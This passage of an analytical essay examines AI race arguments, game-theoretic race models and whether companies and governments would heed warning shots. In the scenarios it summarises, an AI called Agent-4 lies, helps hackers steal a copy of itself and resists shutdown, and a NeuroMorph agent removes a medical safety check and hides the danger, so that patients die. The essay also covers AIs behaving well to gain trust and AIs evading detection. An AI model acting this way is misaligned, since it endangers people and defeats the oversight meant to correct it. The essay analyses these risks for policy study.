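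In his chapter summaries, reposted in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes controlling AI much smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic". He thought a lead was part of the solution, because a country that was well ahead could "cash in" some of its lead by doing extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. He considered a margin of one or two years reasonable and one or two months far more dangerous.

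This is a good argument for having a lead, but it also implies that the leader should give up some of that lead when there is a serious warning. OpenBrain's executives accept only the first part. When researchers ask them to use the lead for safety, they answer that they can't risk losing it.

The audience Kokotajlo polled expected a company to spend only about a month of its lead on safety, far less than Aschenbrenner had in mind.

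Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find other gaps in his plan. The plan assumes America could reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it. America would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without causing unacceptable harm. They share Kokotajlo's worry that superintelligence could help an American dictator take power. The plan also works only if the American government makes safety a priority once it is ahead, which they doubt the Trump administration would do.

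### A close rival may not be racing

Anthropic says Chinese AI is close behind the best American systems. It blames evasion of American export controls and "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they dealt with both problems, and that such a lead would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

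If Anthropic is right, the American government can lengthen its lead without making its own companies go faster. With a lead of that size, OpenBrain could pause for six months to investigate Agent-4 and still be ahead.

A country can be close behind without trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to. It hasn't adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and its government doesn't openly talk or act as though it wants to beat America to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race came almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Many are in the technology industry, which has a commercial interest in the story. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively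 little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that anyone could download many leading models.

American policy hasn't consistently looked like racing either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

This evidence casts doubt on confident claims that China is racing, but it can't rule out a race. A secret programme would leave few public signs, and a government that isn't racing today could start within months, as China's does in *AI 2027*. A company that was only following the leader would still catch up if the leader paused for long enough, but it would be less likely to overtake, especially if it depended on copying American models.

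An American company's closest rival is often another American company. An executive who refuses to pause because a competitor in San Francisco would get ahead can't use the Chinese government to justify that refusal, unless the pause would also let China catch up.

### How decisive the first victory would be

In Aschenbrenner's argument, the winner gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, or enough power to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would give a country that much power. They imagine AI progressing through numbered levels of capability. A country with level-30 AI might easily dominate one with level-15 AI, but not one with level-29 AI.

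It may also be hard to get far ahead. Catching up tends to be easier than leading, because a follower can learn from the leader's models or steal them. Countries that feared domination could sabotage the leader's data centres or even bomb them. Military power also depends on having many weapons, and factories need time to build them, however good the designs are.

An intelligence explosion could overcome some of these obstacles by quickly giving one country a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no country would have the advantage. That is a good reason to avoid an intelligence explosion, but it is less reassuring to a government that thinks its rival will have one and stay in control.

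If decisive power is hard to get, a pause is also less dangerous, because a company that fell two months behind could catch up later using the same methods as its rival. The OpenBrain executives' argument for continuing depends on a small lead being a large advantage. But in the same scenario, China steals an OpenBrain model and still has to compete with OpenBrain months later.

### What a pause is worth

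A calculation with made-up numbers, not taken from any published forecast, shows how the premises work together. A company has to decide whether to pause and investigate a suspicious AI. The company values a catastrophe at 0, its own safe success at 1, and a rival's safe success at *v*.

If the company continues, it wins the race, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. Continuing is therefore worth 0.80. If it pauses, it has a 50% chance of keeping its lead, and in that case the extra safety work cuts the risk to 5%. Otherwise the rival wins, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. The value of pausing is:

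0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 × *v* = 0.475 + 0.4*v*

The company should pause if it thinks a safe victory for its rival would be more than about 81% as good as its own (*v* above about 0.81), and continue if it thinks the rival's victory would be worse than that.

Small changes to the assumptions move this threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Pausing is better if *v* is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.81 |
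| A pause keeps the lead 70% of the time | 0.56 |
| The risk without a pause is 40% for both companies | 0.42 |
| A pause cuts the risk only to 15% | 0.94 |
| Continuing wins the race only 80% of the time | 0.69 |
| The rival pauses too, so the lead is safe | Any value |

Executives who refuse to pause have to say more than "the evidence is inconclusive", because inconclusive evidence can still raise the estimated risk from 20% to 40%, which roughly halves the threshold. They also have to say how bad it would be if the rival won. If *v* = 0, the rival safely building superintelligence is as bad as a catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the Soviet Union was worse than risking nuclear war.

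Most people who would live with the result have no say in choosing *v*. An American executive might set *v* at 0.9 for another American company and 0.3 for the Chinese government. Someone in Brazil might see little difference between an American and a Chinese victory and set it close to 1. With the original numbers, that person would want OpenBrain to pause, while the executive would want to continue against China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also distinguish national interest from the moral case for racing. They mostly discuss whether racing serves a country's own interests, and note that a moral case would need to show that this country's victory is much better for the whole world.

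The example also assumes that a pause makes the AI safer. Supporters of racing argue that alignment researchers need the most advanced systems to study and to use as assistants, so stopping AI progress slows safety research too. If a pause achieved very little, the company would have little reason to risk pausing. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

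They also argue that safety tests lose much of their value if nobody can act on the results. OpenBrain spends time and money looking for signs of misalignment, but much of that effort would be wasted if its leaders would carry on whatever the tests found.

### How careful teams end up taking risks

The worked example treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but in a real race each side reacts to the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

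Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A high *μ* means that capability matters a lot compared with skipping precautions.

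A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The *v* in the worked example is 1 − *e*.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of the *n* teams chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. There, the benefit of being slightly more likely to win balances the extra danger of winning with a less safe AI. Teams choose less safety when there are more of them or more enmity between them, and more safety when skill matters more.

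If everyone's capability is public, the leader's behaviour depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1. If the leader chose complete safety, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. The second team's expected payoff would then be almost 0.8, compared with zero if it let the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.2, where the second team no longer gains by overtaking. The leader still wins, but with an 80% risk of disaster. If enmity were 0.4, the leader could keep its safety at 0.5, and if enmity were 0.2 or less, it could be completely safe.

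The formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

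In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut corners. When enmity is low and skill matters little, though, making everyone's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that, outside the model, secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that teams may need to reach an agreement.

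The model explains how sensible people can end up in a dangerous race that is bad for them too. With two teams, a maximum capability of 1, maximum enmity and no information, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 at equilibrium. Each has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would still have a 50% chance of winning, and its expected payoff would be 0.5.

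No team in the model can pause, discover a warning or share safety research, and Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful. The model therefore shows what happens to safety when teams believe the premises of the race argument, but it can't show whether those premises are true.

### Rivals one month apart

On this model, OpenBrain should be more reckless if its rivals are closer. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) is a story that changes the plot of *AI 2027* to explore a closer race. In the story, two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain, while China is more than six months behind until it steals an American model.

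The three American companies put progress ahead of everything else, because any company that slows down will lose to the others. They also need customers and investors, so they release powerful AI agents earlier than they otherwise would. One of NeuroMorph's agents updates the software that dispenses medicine in a group of hospitals. To make the software faster, the agent removes a safety check that rarely does anything, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. NeuroMorph finds that the agent knew about the danger and didn't tell the engineers.

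The deaths lead to protests and a new law on testing. NeuroMorph withdraws the agent and raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%. It can't rule out that its next model is simply better at hiding misalignment, but it starts using the model internally anyway because OpenBrain is pulling further ahead.

The closer race also gives the government another option when OpenBrain's memo about Agent-4 leaks. Elaris's rival system, Elara-3, is nearly as good, and the President orders the two AIs to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President has it shut down. In *AI 2027*, a divided committee faces the same decision with no comparable system to replace Agent-4.

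OpenBrain loses its lead, but America still has a strong AI. A company may therefore be right that a pause would ruin its own chances, while its country would lose much less. The shutdown does briefly put China ahead, because Agent-4 has already helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. America catches up by giving Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power. The story ends with a treaty and a secret deal that leaves three-quarters of space to two misaligned AIs.

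One story can't show that a smaller lead is safer. This one also assumes that alignment is somewhat easier and the government more competent than in *AI 2027*, and that Agent-4 fights back. Its author gave little weight to extra pressure from the closer race, because OpenBrain spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment even in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, and suggested that America might have kept racing and won. He also said that similar things happen quite often in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises.

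### Risks that come from the race itself

Winning a race doesn't protect a country from all the dangers the race creates. Rendall and colleagues describe three: America could lose the race, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of superintelligence whichever country builds it. Two of these three authors also wrote or contributed to *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent support for the same view.

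AI could lead to war by making it harder to judge which country is stronger. The abilities of a rival's AI are harder to measure than its missiles, so both sides might expect to win. Faster weapons would leave less time to think in a crisis, and weaker countries might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A country might also attack because it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon.

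Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this last possibility. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extremely risky. Yet the same disbelief would make leaders less careful about misalignment. If they came to believe the race was real, they would have more reason both to worry about the technology and to attack the country that was winning.

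Experts in a much larger study also rated competition as one of the most serious AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can change their ratings after seeing each other's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24. "Competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states rush out unsafe AI to gain an advantage, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tying for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

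On average, the experts gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. They put the chance at about 7%, less than half as high, if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. This was one of the largest falls in the study, but Saeri and colleagues caution that the experts may have imagined different precautions, and that risks rated higher to begin with had more room to fall.

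These percentages can't replace the 20% in the worked example. The study counted more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe. The catastrophe in the example, which is worth 0, is far worse. The study is more useful for explaining why companies may not take the precautions themselves. A careful developer is in the same position as Alder, the claims firm, which paid for reviews that mostly benefited other people. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers won't be enough and that governments have to change the incentives.

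### When cooperation becomes the better choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to show how an agreement could change a country's decision. Each country either races or holds back. The table below gives one country's payoffs, and the other country faces the same ones.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
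| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner gains decisive power | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Counting the dangers makes the result worse but doesn't change either country's best choice.

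Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant choice in the third row. This is true only in the narrow sense that racing and holding back now both yield 3 if the rival holds back. If the rival races, racing still yields 1 and holding back yields 0, so a country that was at all unsure whether its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

Their case therefore depends on the last row, where cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint to 5. This turns the race into a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Each country now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or races. Taken literally, the numbers mean that a country should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above one in three, the point at which both choices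 are worth about 1.67. The paper warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, and a lower payoff for cooperation would raise this threshold.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why cooperation could be very valuable. Countries could agree on safety tests and punish violators, perhaps with severe economic sanctions, so careful developers would no longer be at a disadvantage. They could share methods for aligning AI and preventing misuse. Inspections would reduce the fear that a rival was secretly racing, and cooperation would carry a lower risk of war than a race. Like Kokotajlo, they think even the leader has a selfish reason to negotiate. Rivals cooperated on some dangers during the Cold War.

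But the paper doesn't estimate how likely a sufficiently strong agreement is. This is a serious gap, because the fifth premise of the race argument is that no such agreement is available. Large data centres are fairly easy to monitor, and *AI 2040* describes a possible treaty in detail, but nobody has yet shown that the two governments would sign one and keep to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They argue that nobody can be certain of this, and that a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race.

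Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss using threats to hold a rival back. Under a proposal called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, countries would sabotage any project that came too close to superintelligence, first with covert methods or cyberattacks and as a last resort with missiles. Knowing this, neither side would try to build it. This could gain time without a treaty, but it could also start a war if one side mistook an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one. It would also work less well as AI training came to need fewer chips. They are unsure whether countries should try it.

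A country can reduce the risk of catastrophe without any agreement. Rendall and colleagues recommend publishing solutions to the alignment problem, since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because Americans were safer if even an enemy's weapons were secure. In the worked example, the rival wins in half of the cases after a pause, with a 20% risk of catastrophe when it does. If shared research cut that risk to 10%, pausing would be better at any *v* above about 0.72 instead of 0.81.

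All of these measures need preparation, and OpenBrain's committee has left itself almost no time for them. When it meets, it has a two-month lead, no inspectors and no agreement with China. Even Kokotajlo, who favours slowing down, calls a last-minute unilateral pause to solve alignment a "terrifying path", according to Rodriguez.

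## Would people respond to a warning?

OpenBrain's committee has so little time because the company discounted every earlier warning, and many of the other scenarios depend on people discounting warnings in a similar way. If real executives and officials would react more strongly, those scenarios are too pessimistic, even if they describe the AI's danger accurately.

### Five ways to discount evidence

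The characters seldom ignore evidence completely. They usually give it less weight in one of five ways:

- They demand proof from the doubters, so work continues until somebody shows that the system is dangerous.
- They explain each anomaly separately and never ask how likely all of them are together.
- They treat a vanished symptom as a cure.
- They restrict knowledge to people who have a stake in continuing.
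- They depend on the system under suspicion, either for essential work or for help in checking it.

| Scenario | Demand proof | Explain separately | Vanished symptom | Restrict knowledge | Depend on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cotra's story about Magma | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable | No | No | Yes | No | No |
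| CFG's "Take-off" | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Critch's production web | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* | No | Yes | No | No | No |

In Critch's story, the demand for proof comes from competition law. *AI 2027* has all five habits, partly because it describes its company's meetings in the most detail. The table doesn't show how common the habits are in real companies. Kokotajlo worked on two of these six scenarios and advised CFG on a third, so they aren't six independent opinions.

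These are habits of organisations more than biases that psychologists have measured. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* notes that many experiments on cognitive bias failed to replicate, but it predicts that some of the biases that did replicate will distort judgements about AI.

Researchers can easily make the mistake of explaining anomalies one at a time, because each explanation can be good. Suppose they start with a 10% suspicion that a system is misaligned, then see three odd results, each twice as likely from a misaligned system as from an aligned one. Any one of these raises the suspicion only to about 18%, but all three together raise it to 47% if they are independent. If all three come from the same faulty detector, they provide little more evidence than one result would.

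Some characters take the evidence seriously and carry on anyway, as NeuroMorph does after the hospital deaths. Better evidence alone wouldn't change decisions like these.

### Why someone might deploy a system they don't trust

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He asks why anyone would deploy an AI that will in fact seek power over people in ways nobody intended, and considers both mistaken decisions and knowingly risky ones.

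Whether people respond to a warning depends partly on what decision-makers believe and partly on what they expect to gain or lose. They may think the AI is safe because they tested it too little, because it deceived them, or because conditions in use differ from those in the tests. Carlsmith lists seven attractions of deploying: profit, power, solving social problems, prestige, the thrill of scientific progress, keeping up with a competitor, and stopping someone else from deploying first. Only the last two require a rival. A company can also make money from a system that later acts against people, or expect any misbehaviour to be rare, small or easy to contain.

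Most of the harm from misbehaviour falls on people outside the company, so a company may take a risk that is bad for the world as a whole. Carlsmith puts the direct cost to Boeing of the 737 MAX crashes at about $20 billion. Suppose an AI company would lose the same amount if its system misbehaved, and would gain $10 billion from deploying now instead of waiting if it didn't. If *p* is the chance of misbehaviour, the company expects to profit when 10 × (1 − *p*) is more than 20 × *p*, or when *p* is below one in three. If misbehaviour would cost the whole world $1 trillion, deploying is worthwhile for the world only when *p* is below about 1%. A warning that raised the estimate of *p* from 0.5% to 10% would therefore be a good reason to stop, but the company would still expect to profit by going ahead.

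The danger also grows with the number of companies. If 20 developers each run an independent 2% risk, there is a 33% chance that at least one system misbehaves. The developers will also judge the risk differently, and the first to deploy may be the one that underestimated it most. Carlsmith compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

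Carlsmith thinks the strongest pull toward using the AI may simply be that it is useful. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than people, which will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. The chimps don't care about helping humans and would seize power if that got them more food. They work in a secure laboratory until a pandemic like Covid-19 starts, when everyone knows they could quickly design a vaccine. Carlsmith expects somebody would then give them more freedom, and people who refused to use them would start losing elections and wars to people who used them.

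Carlsmith doesn't expect anyone to deploy a system that is obviously misbehaving, because the system would be useless. People wouldn't fly if engineers couldn't stop planes from crashing. He also notes that drug companies gain a lot by being first to market, yet they haven't raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation, lawsuits and customers. We can't tell from abstract models of a race whether AI will turn out the same way.

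### What Carlsmith expects from warning shots

Carlsmith uses "warning shot" for any case in which people catch and correct a fairly weak AI that is seeking power, even if researchers provoked the behavior in a laboratory. Many of these cases would be too small or obscure to meet a definition that requires a serious public incident. He thinks warning shots should worry people a great deal, and that it is best if they come early, because weak systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to learn from what happened.

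He gives three reasons why they may not be enough. First, recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and training may remove only the lies that people can detect, as Cotra also argued. Second, warnings may become rarer as AIs get better at predicting which attempts will fail. An AI that understands why power is useful may learn almost at once why it shouldn't get caught, so the period of obvious misbehaviour could be very short, even if AI in general improves slowly. Third, some developers may know about the danger and accept it, which puts pressure on careful developers to do the same.

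But Carlsmith also describes how a serious incident could lead companies to recall products, legislators to pass laws, and governments to agree on bans that nobody would have considered before. He expects these responses to work less well if AI improves very quickly, if the safe methods make an AI much less capable than the risky ones, or if deployed systems behave well for years until they have a good chance of winning.

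Joe Carlsmith's probabilities are more hopeful about people's responses than most of the scenarios are. In 2021 he multiplied six probabilities to estimate a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The first three concern whether people can build such systems, want to, and find dangerous ones much easier to build than safe ones. If all of that is true, he gave a 65% chance that deployed systems would do more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, and if they did, a 40% chance that they would go on to permanently disempower humanity. Multiplying these gives 26%, so even in a world where dangerous AI is tempting to deploy, he thought people would avoid permanent disempowerment about three times out of four. One of his main reasons for doubting that a trillion-dollar disaster would happen was that he expected a good number of warning shots first.

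Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. His added note gives no new figures for each step, so it is unclear whether he had lost confidence in people's responses or changed his mind about something else, such as how soon such AI would arrive. He had already warned that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Sleepwalk bias

People who predict disasters often forget that other people will try to prevent them. Schubert (2016) calls this tendency "sleepwalk bias" in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. His examples include Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert a revolution, and the Y2K bug, a computer date-storage fault that many people feared would cause chaos on 1 January 2000. He thinks many such disasters could have happened if people hadn't worked hard to stop them.

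He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. People also switch between predicting a disaster and warning that it will happen unless somebody acts. A prediction may be the better way to get action, even though it will turn out false if that action prevents the disaster. A warning about what happens if nobody acts sounds less urgent, because everyone knows that somebody will do something.

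Schubert later made the same objection to a scenario by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn. In the scenario, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets the story as fast as it would forget an oil spill. Schubert replied that he would expect a much stronger reaction, because people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to many more, while AI is new, poorly understood and getting more powerful every year.

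When President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in 2023, some people who worried about AI said that five years earlier they would have thought such a strong response very unlikely. Schubert answered that their view of society must have been seriously wrong. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so people can also underestimate how quickly a response can be undone.

The charge of sleepwalk bias doesn't quite fit *AI 2027*. Congress, the public and foreign governments all react strongly to the leaked memo, and the people who fail to heed the warning are six members of one committee. It is much more plausible that six insiders would make a bad decision than that a whole society would fail to notice.

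After readers had commented on his post, Schubert added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen at all.
- More immediate concerns crowd it out, especially for voters.
- Conflict gets in the way, or everyone hopes that someone else will pay for the solution.
- The problem is technically harder than people thought.

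OpenBrain's leaders face almost all of these conditions in October 2027, so Schubert's list makes their decision more believable. The production web develops more slowly, which should give people a better chance of stopping it, but the conditions about uncertainty and about who bears the consequences still apply. His criticism is strongest against a scenario like Hobbhahn's, in which AI visibly kills people and there is time to respond. Schubert guesses that forecasters predict about the same amount of sleepwalking in every situation, when they should predict a lot in some and very little in others.

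Even in 2016, he offered the bias only as a reason to be somewhat less worried. People concerned about extinction may already have corrected for it, perhaps too much. He also warned that optimistic predictions can make a disaster more likely, because people who expect others to prevent it may do less themselves.

### Slow adoption as time to respond

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that people will also have plenty of time to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies then have to build products, customers have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned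 their factories around them, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station.

They expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are most dangerous. One company's AI tool for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and medical device regulators add further checks.

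Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often race each other at the expense of safety, and give examples from American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation. In their account, these races happened because other people bore the cost of accidents, and ended once regulation made the companies pay. In the example of the AI company, a fine or lawsuit that raised its loss from $20 billion to $190 billion would lower the risk it was willing to take from 33% to 5%. A warning of a 10% risk would then be enough to stop it.

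Narayanan and Kapoor's main example from AI is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead of Cruise, which was more aggressive and had worse safety results. Cruise lost its licence and later shut down. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously careless, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety helped cause these failures. The sample is small, but it shows that a company can fall behind its competitors by ignoring warnings.

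They treat deception by an AI as an engineering problem. A system has to perform reliably in unimportant jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones, and developers can use other AIs to examine it. This is a good answer to an AI that is clumsy or takes orders too literally, but it works much less well against one that behaves well in unimportant jobs in order to get important ones.

The argument from slow adoption is also weakest for internal deployment. OpenBrain doesn't need to persuade a hospital or a regulator before it assigns its research to Agent-4. The users are its own engineers, who are probably the fastest adopters in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI that improves its own design still can't overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the need for experiments on people or for new laws. Those obstacles would slow Agent-4's effect on the economy, but they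 wouldn't give OpenBrain's safety team more time to discover Agent-4's goals.

The essay has drawn many replies. Prospect (2025) called AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *AI is not normal technology* accepts the points about slow adoption but argues that the essay understates how much AI could change human life. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with the essay about jobs but not about safety. He argued that extraordinary government action is justified because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect.

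Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They pointed out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. They didn't expect the transition to be smooth by default. They proposed resilience, or strengthening hospitals, power grids and other likely targets so that an attack does less damage. But they conceded that the American government was bad at the ordinary policymaking this requires, and had done little. In slides for a World Bank conference the year before, Narayanan had described preparation for catastrophic risks as "on track".

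They also acknowledged, in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In the outline of his July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes the framework as correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity", though he added that he wasn't losing sleep over self-improvement. *AI 2027* assumes this kind of discontinuity, so the two sides disagree mostly about whether the intelligence explosion will happen, and less about how people would behave during one.

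### How well the historical comparisons fit

Optimists and pessimists both cite nuclear power. Carlsmith says that well-known accidents contributed to a large decline in its use in countries such as the United States, and that this decline may have done more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor say that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe power stations, because an accident would harm their own people.

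This supports the idea that people react strongly to a frightening accident. It is less reassuring about *AI 2027*, where both governments see AI much as they might see a weapon, as something that will decide who controls the future. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also acknowledge that a government could accept accidents at home so that its AI industry wins, though they saw no sign of this in 2025. Carlsmith points out that a faulty AI, unlike a faulty reactor, might try to pass its inspections.

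Carlsmith's main example of failure is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and scientists were approaching a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions continued. He acknowledges that harm from AI could be faster and easier to trace to its cause, which would make a response more likely.

He mentions Chernobyl and Covid-19 mainly to give a sense of scale. By the estimates he uses, Chernobyl cost about $770 billion and Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so his trillion-dollar AI disaster would cost somewhat more than Chernobyl and far less than Covid-19. These figures don't predict how people would respond, since Cruise lost its licence over accidents that cost a tiny fraction of either. Covid-19 also appears in his story about the chimps, where the pandemic leads people to take a risk they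 had been avoiding. An emergency can make people more careful about the technology that caused it, but it can also make them accept more risk from a technology that might end it.

Whether people can tell what caused the harm seems to matter more. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to explain why regulators dealt with self-driving cars much faster than with social media. Everyone can see that a car has crashed, but researchers still argue about what recommendation algorithms do to users. RAND's players similarly couldn't tell whether China or a rogue AI had attacked Los Angeles.

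*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* cites Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as a warning that worked. Americans already knew that Soviet science was advancing, but they remained complacent until the launch in 1957. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American research, had tripled. This is good evidence that a shock can prompt action when forecasts can't. But Sputnik was a warning about a rival, and Americans responded by racing harder, whereas the evidence against Agent-4 calls for slowing down. If OpenBrain learned on the same day that its own AI was lying and that DeepCent had caught up, the history of Sputnik suggests that the news about DeepCent would have more effect.

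Readers of Schubert's post gave counterexamples, including the First World War, the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert replied that he had claimed only that people sleepwalk into disaster less often than forecasters expect, not that they never do. To test that, as another reader suggested, someone would have to collect a representative sample of past warnings and count how many disasters people prevented. All the writers have instead picked their own examples. Even the successes would be hard to count. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but one reader pointed to several close calls and doubted that people had seen the danger and avoided it.

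### When a warning is most likely to change a decision

People are most likely to respond to a warning if it comes while they can still manage without the system. In AI 2027, OpenBrain could have restricted Agent-3 in April without losing much, but by October every part of the company relied on Agent-4.

Before people outside the company can respond to a warning sign, they need to hear about it and be able to trace it to the AI. Laws don't guarantee this. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* identifies important limits in the European duty to report incidents, and suggests that American state laws may be no better suited to events like the Hugging Face breach. Outsiders can help only if some of them also have the power to stop the system. In *AI 2027*, the public and foreign governments lack that power.

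Lowering the cost of waiting also helps. In the example of the AI company, most of the $10 billion might be business it would lose to a rival. If a rule made the rival wait too, the company might lose only $2 billion by waiting, and it would stop at any risk above 9% instead of 33%. The same 10% warning would then change its decision without a larger fine or better evidence.

These conditions are hard to meet together, because it usually takes an accident to persuade outsiders, and by then the system may be in wide use. A developer can partly avoid this problem by deciding in advance which test results will make it stop, and by giving the decision to someone who doesn't profit from continuing. Its staff would then have to show only that the AI had failed the test, rather than prove in the middle of a race that it is dangerous. Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds suggests that even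 a failed test can be hard to establish.

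## The dates the scenarios assume and how they have held up

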